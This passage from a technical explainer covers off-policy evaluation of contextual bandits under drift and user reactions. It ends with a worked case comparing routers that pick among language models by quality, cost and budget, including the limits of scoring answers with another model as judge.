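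Sometimes an operator wants to estimate how well a learning algorithm would do when its choices depend on the data it collects along the way. If the old policy chose uniformly at random, the operator can replay the log. The new algorithm chooses an action for each logged context. If its choice matches the logged action, the algorithm receives the reward and learns from it. Otherwise, the operator skips the record. With three headlines to choose from, about a third of the records remain.

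*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026), which studies late outcomes, recommends doubly robust estimates for fixed policies and replay for measuring how fast a bandit learns from a given reward signal. The value of a fixed policy doesn't measure that speed. When the logged actions weren't chosen uniformly at random, Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, fit a simulator to the log, run the algorithm in it, and include uncertainty about the simulator in their interval estimate. This avoids large weights, but the result depends on the simulator having the right form.

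### When the log describes last month

All three methods estimate a policy's value for the period when the site collected the log. Suppose B's click rate is 10% on weekdays and 30% at weekends. A log of whole weeks gives an estimate of about 16%, which is right on average for the past week but about half the true rate for next Saturday. More data only makes the 16% more precise. The confidence sequences of Waudby-Smith and colleagues remain valid when rewards drift for outside reasons, but they cover the average value so far, not next month's value.

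The off-policy estimator for the future value (OPFV), from Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, relies on patterns that recur. The analyst chooses a time feature φ, such as the day of the week or the season. For a future time t′, the estimator changes the doubly robust formula in two ways:

1. It applies the correction only to records with the same time feature as t′, and divides their weights by the share of such records in the log. For next Saturday, the weekend records count 7/2 = 3.5 times as much as before. With a propensity of 0.1, each weekend click on B then counts 35-fold.
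2. It includes time in the reward model and uses the model's predictions for t′ as the baseline.

If weekends keep their 30% click rate, the correction recovers it even with a poor reward model. If the rate is about to fall to 20%, the model has to predict that fall. Shimizu and colleagues prove that the bias depends only on how well the model predicts the change between past and future times that share a feature. A model that predicts a drop from 50% to 40% would add no bias here, because the size of the drop is right even though both rates are wrong, while one that predicts 30% for both times would leave an error of 10 points. The baseline also averages over every visitor in the log, so the mix of visitors at t′ needs to match the mix in the whole log.

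With finer time features, the matching records are closer to the target, but there are fewer of them. The paper's method estimates the squared bias and variance for each candidate feature, then selects the feature with the smallest sum.

The synthetic test used a one-year log of 1,000 records to estimate a policy's value at times in the following year. There were ten actions, and the reward depended partly on eight recurring seasons. OPFV's estimates followed the true value through the second year, while the standard estimators had large biases. Prognosticator, an earlier method that estimates a policy's value in each past period and extrapolates the trend, was far off in some seasons. All methods did about equally well when the seasons accounted for a fifth of the reward function or less.

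The simulation was designed so that every season would repeat, but a real one-year log contains each season only once, so an operator can't tell from it whether a summer effect will return. For changes without a precedent, an operator can only model the trend or guard against a range of outcomes, as distributionally robust learning does.

The test on real data involved learning a policy rather than estimating the value of a given one. It used two months of logs from Kuaishou, a video app, and each method learned from the first month. The reward was a user's watch time divided by the video's length, which can exceed 1 when the user replays the video.

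| Method | Estimated value in the second month | Standard deviation over 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| OPFV with a tuned time feature | 1.67 | 0.63 |
| OPFV with the day of the week | 1.60 | 0.56 |
| Reward model without time features | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Prognosticator | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 1.15 | 0.57 |
| Inverse propensity | 1.02 | 0.70 |

The paper calls the improvement over existing methods large, but the evidence for that is weak. If the runs are independent, the tuned version's lead of 0.19 over the plain reward model has a standard error of about 0.22. The values in the table are also off-policy estimates, averaged over three estimators, because nobody ran these policies on the app. The tuned version's lead over inverse propensity weighting is more convincing, at about twice its standard error.

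### When users react to the policy itself

Logs are least informative about a new policy that would change its users. In the earlier headline example, readers lose trust for one round after clickbait. Suppose a site shows clickbait in a random 90% of rounds and records every propensity exactly. The inverse propensity estimates then approach these values:

| Policy | Estimate from the log | Actual reward per round |
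|---|---|---|
| Always sober | 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Always clickbait | 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35 | 0.30 |

Like ordinary regret, and unlike policy regret, the estimate scores sober headlines on readers who mostly see clickbait. Weighting can't change those readers.

If the site knows that trust lasts exactly one round, it can discard all rounds except those in which both the current and the previous headline were sober. These rounds average 0.6 and make up 1% of the log, or 10,000 rounds in a million. If trust depended on the last ten headlines, only one round in a hundred billion would qualify.

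*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that earns 8 a day by walking and 10 by running. Running wears out the motors, which lowers later returns from both. If each day of running lowers them by 5%, a robot that always runs earns less than 8 from the sixth day on. The estimated return from walking also falls over time in its log. An analyst who attributes this decline to outside causes will conclude that running is still better each day.

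OPEN first estimates what the new policy would have earned in each past episode. It then fits a regression for how performance changes from one episode to the next, giving more weight to episodes in which the old policy acted like the new one. This lets it forecast how the new policy would perform if it were actually used. OPEN assumes that the way changes happen stays fixed, and that a policy's recent performance is enough to predict its next change. A loyal reader who is tired of clickbait and a new reader who is still curious may have the same click rate today and very different ones next month, which would break the second assumption. The log must also contain enough behaviour like the new policy's.

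Where those conditions are doubtful, the operator needs an experiment that assigns each user to one policy long enough for the effects to develop. In the headline example, one random group of readers would see only sober headlines and another only clickbait. After the first round, their click rates would be 60% and 30%, whereas clickbait has the higher rate in the log. Randomizing each visit would again give every reader a mixture. The two groups' policies should also learn from separate data, because otherwise clicks from the clickbait group would influence what the sober group sees.

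If users affect one another, for example by sharing articles or competing for the same products, the operator can assign whole regions instead. If a policy's effects fade quickly, the operator can also switch everyone between policies in alternating blocks of time, which work like the mini-batches described earlier. All these designs have fewer independent units than visits, since even a thousand visits by one reader provide little evidence of how other readers would react.

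### What to set up before the policy runs

Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to repair. The site should record the propensity of the action it actually displayed, at the moment of choice and after any business rules, along with the context, the time and the policy version. Swaminathan and Joachims provide a simple test of these records. The weights for any policy that the log covers should average about 1. With 1,000 rounds and a propensity of 0.1, the average for "always show B" should be within about 0.2 of 1. If the log recorded the propensity as 0.2 by mistake, the average would be near 0.5. The test can miss errors that cancel out across contexts.

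Giving every action a minimum probability keeps later evaluation possible. To estimate a click rate near 20% with a standard error of one percentage point, a site needs to show the action about 1,600 times. With a minimum, or floor, of 1%, that takes 160,000 rounds. If the action's click rate is five percentage points below the best one's, the site loses about 80 clicks. Hadad and colleagues used a floor of t^(−0.7)/3 in their simulations, which falls to about one showing in 9,500 by round 100,000. A shrinking floor suits fixed rewards, but a site with drifting rewards needs a floor that doesn't keep shrinking.

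The site can also set aside a small share of visits for uniformly random choices and keep their rewards out of the policy's training data. The averages from this holdout are not biased by adaptive choice and need no weighting. One percent of a million visits, split among three headlines, gives about 3,300 showings of each. At a click rate of 4%, the standard error for each headline is about 0.3 percentage points. These visits also make replay possible. However, readers in this holdout still see the site's usual headlines on their other visits, so measuring the policy's long-term effect requires a second holdout of users who stay on a fixed policy for months.

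An operator can test an estimator on a past policy change before relying on it. For example, the operator can use January's log to predict what February's policy would earn, then compare the prediction with February's actual rewards. A gap wider than the confidence interval points to wrong propensities, missing coverage, drift or a reaction by users. If the random holdout's click rates also changed between the two months, propensity errors alone can't explain the gap.

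## A worked case: routing requests among language models

Companies that use language models can often choose among several at very different prices. A router is a program that picks one model for each request. This is a contextual bandit problem, with the request as the context and the models as the actions. The router receives feedback on the quality and cost of the chosen model's answer, but not on what the other models would have answered.

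Rewards and costs also drift, because providers update models without notice, change prices and release new models. Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, gives the example of OpenAI halving the input price of its GPT-4o model in 2024. The router in that paper, also called ParetoBandit, combines several methods from earlier sections. Its main tests use three models:

| Model | Cost per request | Average quality (0 to 1) | Price score |
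|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | $0.00003 | 0.793 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large | $0.00053 | 0.923 | 0.33 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | $0.015 | 0.932 | 0.58 |

The price score puts each model's list price on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1, so that a 500-fold difference in price doesn't swamp small differences in quality.

### How ParetoBandit chooses

ParetoBandit describes each request by 25 numbers that summarize the text and a constant. As in LinUCB, each model has its own matrix A and vector b, which give a predicted quality and a bonus for uncertainty. When a model gets a new result, the router first multiplies that model's A and b by 0.997 once for every request since its last update. A result therefore keeps 37% of its weight after 333 requests and 5% after 1,000. If the router hasn't called a model for some time, it also raises that model's bonus by a factor of up to 14.

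The router then picks the model with the highest value of

predicted quality + bonus − (0.3 + λ) × price score,

where λ is a price on spending that starts at zero. The operator sets a ceiling on the average cost per request. After each request, the router updates a running average of costs and adds 0.05 × (running average / ceiling − 1) to λ, keeping it between 0 and 5.

Without the bonuses, Llama scores 0.793 on an average request when λ = 0, Mistral scores 0.823 and Gemini scores 0.757. If the running average of spending is twice the ceiling, λ rises by 0.05 per request. After two such requests, λ is 0.1, Mistral's score is 0.790, and Llama ranks first. Once spending drops below the ceiling, λ falls and Mistral ranks first again.

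A second rule guards against individual expensive requests. When λ is above zero, the router excludes models that cost more than the highest price divided by 1 + λ, which always rules out the most expensive model.

Before going live, the router gets a warm start from 8,374 requests that all three models have answered. It scales these data to count as 1,164 requests per model. After 500 live requests, discounting has reduced the old data to the equivalent of 1,164 × 0.997⁵⁰⁰, or about 259 requests. If a model received all 500, its new data now carry the same weight as the old. A model that receives a tenth of the traffic reaches that point after the router has handled about 1,190 live requests.

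Taberner-Miller notes that the usual regret theorems don't cover this combination, so the case for it rests on experiments.

### Tests with injected drift

All the drift in these experiments was artificial. The three models had answered every test request in advance, and another language model, DeepSeek-R1, had scored the answers. Taberner-Miller then changed prices or scores in the resulting table partway through each run. Each experiment had 20 runs, and each run had 1,824 requests in three equal stages (normal, changed and normal again).

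In the first test, Gemini's price fell to the cheapest model's price and later went back up. ParetoBandit used Gemini more while it was cheap, which raised average quality by 0.071 under a tight ceiling of $0.0003 and by 0.018 under a loose one of $0.0019. The table gives spending as a multiple of the tight ceiling.

| Router | Before | Gemini cheap | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoBandit | 1.01 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
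| No discounting, fixed cost weight | 1.07 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Discounting, fixed cost weight | 2.62 | 0.88 | 5.50 |

Discounting old data without putting a price on spending led to heavy overspending. As old data fade, the exploration bonuses grow, and the router sends requests to the expensive model more often.

In the second test, Mistral's quality fell from about 0.92 to 0.75 while its price stayed the same. Under a moderate ceiling of $0.00066, ParetoBandit reduced Mistral's share of requests from 71% only to 50%, even though the weakened Mistral was worse than Llama on average and cost 18 times as much. After Mistral's quality returned, its share rose only to 54% over the remaining 608 requests. Average quality recovered to 0.863, compared with 0.885 at the start. In further tests, the router recovered to at least 97% of its earlier quality within 608 requests if the drop was no more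 than about 17%, and within 1,216 requests if it was no more than about 30%.

A router can stay under the ceiling and still spend the money poorly. Sending every request to Mistral would cost $0.00053 per request, which is below the moderate ceiling of $0.00066, and earn a quality of 0.923. ParetoBandit averaged 0.890 under the same ceiling, even without drift. Its choices in the second test suggest why. Sending 71% of requests to Mistral uses about $0.00038 of the $0.00066, and the remaining money covers Gemini on only about 2% of requests. That leaves 27% for Llama, and the average quality of this mix is about 0.89.

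The router handled new models better. Taberner-Miller added a fourth model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, with no earlier data about it, and sent it 20 requests regardless of its score. When the new model was good and cheap, the router adopted it within about 142 requests in all 80 runs. When it was cheap but poor, the router rejected it every time.

The warm start reduced total regret from 87 to 55 in runs without a spending ceiling or drift. But when the offline data had Llama's and Gemini's scores swapped and counted as 1,000 requests, the warm start raised median regret to 107, compared with 78 for a router that started without data.

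The router performed best on stable data when it gave old observations full weight, so tuning on that data alone would have removed the discounting. Taberner-Miller therefore chose settings that also performed well in a simulated model failure.

### A stream of better models

Li and Li (2025) prove in *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs* that when models improve over time, any router's worst-case regret over T requests is at least of order T^(2/3).

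Their construction splits T requests into about T^(1/3) periods, each with a different best model. As in the earlier lower bound for drifting rewards, the best model leads by so little that its period ends before the router can identify it. A million requests would be split into 100 periods of 10,000. With a lead of 0.01, the router loses about 100 units of reward per period and 10,000 in total, which is T^(2/3).

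Unlike in the earlier bound, the scores of all new models rise over time, so even a weak new model can beat the previous best, and data on old models lose their value. This bound holds even if the router can use every model at any time. Because the number of periods grows only as T^(1/3), the loss per request shrinks as T grows. If a new best model instead arrived every 10,000 requests, the loss per request would stay near 0.01.

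In practice, a service may be able to run only a few models at once and change them only at scheduled updates. Li and Li propose StageRoute for this case. At each update it selects up to M models, using optimistic estimates of their quality and cost, and between updates it divides requests among them within the budget. With K updates and N models arriving over time, its regret is at most of order √(MKT) + NT/(MK), ignoring logarithms. For a million requests, 20 models and room for 7 at once, this gives:

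| Updates | Learning about running models | Missing good new models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8,400 | 286,000 | 294,000 |
| 100 | 26,500 | 28,600 | 55,000 |
| 1,000 | 83,700 | 2,900 | 87,000 |

The benchmark can adopt new models only at the same updates, so these figures leave out the loss from waiting for the next one.

Li and Li ran a simulation with 36,497 requests and recorded answers from 11 models, starting with five models and releasing another every 5,000 requests. StageRoute briefly explored each new model and then settled close to the best set. No model changed after its release, so the simulation tests how the router handles new models but not silent updates to existing ones.

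### Frozen and updated routers

*OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a LinUCB router with two modes. In frozen mode, it keeps its coefficients fixed and doesn't explore. In continued-update mode, it explores and learns from the reward of each model it calls. This mode can adapt to drift, but it doesn't discount older data, so it will adapt more slowly the longer it runs.

In May 2026, OrcaRouter ranked second on RouterArena, a public leaderboard with 8,400 requests, with a combined accuracy and cost score of 72.1. The entry was named OrcaRouter-Adaptive, but it ran in frozen mode with a fixed set of ten models. The result therefore supports the router's training before deployment but is not evidence about whether updates help under drift.

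Other results from Bao and colleagues show how little a router may learn from bandit feedback alone. Always using the best single model scored 70.3, while four versions of the router trained only on the rewards of chosen models scored between 69.8 and 70.7. Those versions had 5,000 training requests which, if split evenly among ten models, would give 500 rewards to estimate each model's 424 coefficients. Versions trained on every model's score for the leaderboard's own requests reached about 74, but they had also seen the test requests.

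DR-Sparse, a router from September 2026, gets more complete feedback during operation. Lee and Wong (2026), in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, designed it for services that share limited resources, such as computing time, among all requests:

1. For a random share ρ of requests, the service runs all the models and scores every answer. Lee and Wong call this a shadow audit.
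2. The router estimates each model's quality and resource use from the audits among the last W requests, keeping only the s most important features.
3. It lowers the quality estimates and raises the resource estimates by a margin for error. It then subtracts a price for each resource and picks the model with the highest score.
4. A final check blocks any choice that would exceed the remaining budget.

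LinUCB gives a bonus to models whose reward estimates are uncertain, whereas DR-Sparse penalizes them because its audits already provide exploration. The main terms of DR-Sparse's regret bound are T√(s/(ρW)) for estimation error and W · V for outdated data, where V is the total drift. If the window W is chosen to minimize the sum of these terms, cutting the audit rate ρ from 28% to 1% roughly triples that sum.

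Lee and Wong tested the router on 4,800 artificial requests with four models, two budgets and two sudden changes. It earned 97.6% as much as a router that was always given the current averages, compared with 96.9% for a frozen version. A version that kept its entire history also earned 97.6%, so updating helped slightly and forgetting old data made no measurable difference.

The service audited all of the first 400 requests and about 28% of those that followed. Each audit required three extra answers, so the later audits added an average of 0.84 answers per request. The two budgets don't include these extra answers. Based on the models' typical computing needs, the audits would use about as much computing time as normal service. Lee and Wong say that the simulation doesn't show how large the gains would be with real language models. They propose collecting requests over several periods and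 running them on every model, which would separate changes in the requests from changes in the models.

### Estimated rewards for models that weren't called

A cheaper way to get extra feedback is to train a predictor on old answers and use it to estimate how well the models that weren't chosen would have done. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to use these estimates, called surrogate rewards. CABS-C trains one reward model on true and surrogate rewards together. CABS-D runs CABS-C alongside an ordinary bandit learner and gives more weight to whichever seems to do better.

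If the router gets m surrogate rewards per request, the exploration term in CABS-C's regret bound shrinks by a factor of √(m+1), or about 2.2 for m = 4, but a second term grows with the surrogates' errors. The table shows average utility (accuracy minus weighted cost) on RouterBench, a set of recorded answers, for different weights on cost.

| Method | Low weight | Medium weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
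| LinUCB | 0.628 | 0.544 | 0.508 |
| CABS-C | 0.635 | 0.531 | 0.496 |
| CABS-D | 0.675 | 0.582 | 0.547 |
| LinUCB with every model's true reward | 0.684 | 0.602 | 0.566 |

Pooling the two kinds of reward did worse than LinUCB in two of the three cases, while CABS-D performed nearly as well as learning from every true reward.

The guarantees assume that the predictor's error for each model consists of a constant bias and random noise. Sridhar and colleagues found that the errors also depended on the request. CABS-D should limit the harm from these errors, but it evaluates CABS-C partly on surrogate rewards, so a predictor that overrates a model can also inflate CABS-C's evaluation. The tests used a fixed set of models and didn't include silent updates. After such an update, a predictor trained on old answers would keep predicting the old quality.

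### Quality scored by another model

ParetoBandit maximizes DeepSeek-R1's scores, which are only a proxy for how useful the answers are to people. To check whether the results depend on this judge, Taberner-Miller had GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-3.7-Sonnet score the three models' answers to 2,000 requests. All three judges ranked the routed models in the same order on average. But on individual requests, each of the other two judges picked the same best model as DeepSeek-R1 only about half the time.

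The table shows the average score from each judge for three ways of choosing a model, ignoring cost.

| Judge | Always Gemini-2.5-Pro | DeepSeek-R1's favourite per request | This judge's favourite per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.935 | 0.966 | 0.966 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.979 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 0.928 | 0.923 | 0.948 |

Always using Gemini gets about 98% of the best possible score under both of the other judges, while DeepSeek-R1's choices get at least 97%, a figure Taberner-Miller stresses. The apparent benefit of choosing separately for each request therefore disappears when another judge scores the answers, although routing can still save money.

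The check also can't reveal a bias that all three judges share, such as a preference for long answers. As with biased raters, detecting it requires evidence from outside the scores, and the study collected no human ratings. OrcaRouter's leaderboard score comes from a benchmark's grading. On live traffic, the operator would have to supply a quality signal, which Bao and colleagues did not test.

### Answers that change the next request

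In a conversation, the next request depends on the last answer, so the router's choices affect its later contexts. *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution* (Poon, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studies conversations with a limited number of steps. The conversation ends if the user is satisfied. Otherwise, the next prompt incorporates the previous answer in a way the router can't predict. In the paper's experiments, models called later in a conversation often did better when they could see earlier attempts.

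Their router applies LinUCB at every step. Over T conversations, with K models and d features, it has what they call myopic regret of order √(KdTH), ignoring logarithmic factors. Myopic regret compares the chosen model with the best one for the prompt that arrived. Like ordinary regret, it takes as given the history that the router created.

Suppose a terse model satisfies 50% of users with its first answer and a detailed one satisfies 45%. Among the remaining users, a follow-up answer satisfies 20% of those who got the terse answer and 60% of those who got the detailed one, because the detailed answer gave them more to build on. Starting with the terse model satisfies 60% of users within two steps, while starting with the detailed one satisfies 78%. A router that starts with the terse model has no myopic regret at the first step, yet it leaves nearly twice as many users unsatisfied after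 the second.

Poon and colleagues leave out regret over whole conversations because it would require a model of how prompts change, so their theorem doesn't show whether short-sighted choices are good enough. An operator could test this without such a model by randomly assigning whole conversations to different routers. The tests of ParetoBandit, StageRoute, OrcaRouter, DR-Sparse and the surrogate methods all use requests that don't depend on earlier answers, so they can't detect how a routing choice affects later prompts.

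### Improvements in neglected models

A router that rarely calls a model may not detect that the model has improved, a case of greedy lock-in with drifting rewards. Taberner-Miller claims that ParetoBandit's growing bonus ensures that it retries neglected models, but the bonus has an upper limit. With typical features and data worth 1,164 requests, a model's bonus starts at about 0.0015 and reaches its maximum of about 0.02 after about 1,760 requests without a call. In the earlier example with λ = 0, Llama trails Mistral by 0.03 on an average request, so the bonus alone would not close the gap even if Llama had become the better model. Taberner-Miller acknowledges in the paper's appendix that the cost penalty can exceed the bonus.

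The experiments don't test this case. Mistral still got half the traffic when its quality recovered, so the router had plenty of new data on it. Gemini-2.5-Flash got 20 guaranteed requests because the operator knew it was new, but an operator wouldn't know about a silent update. A frozen OrcaRouter would never detect an improvement. DR-Sparse could, since its audits cover every model. Its simulation includes silent updates, but only with artificial data and a high audit rate.

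Changes take longer to detect at lower audit rates. If scores for single answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting an improvement of 0.05 takes about 64 scores, or 6,400 requests at an audit rate of 1%. These extra calls would cost almost nothing for Llama, but for Gemini they would add about $0.00015 per request, or 23% of the moderate ceiling. Gemini is therefore the most expensive model to check, and it is also the one a budget-limited router calls least.
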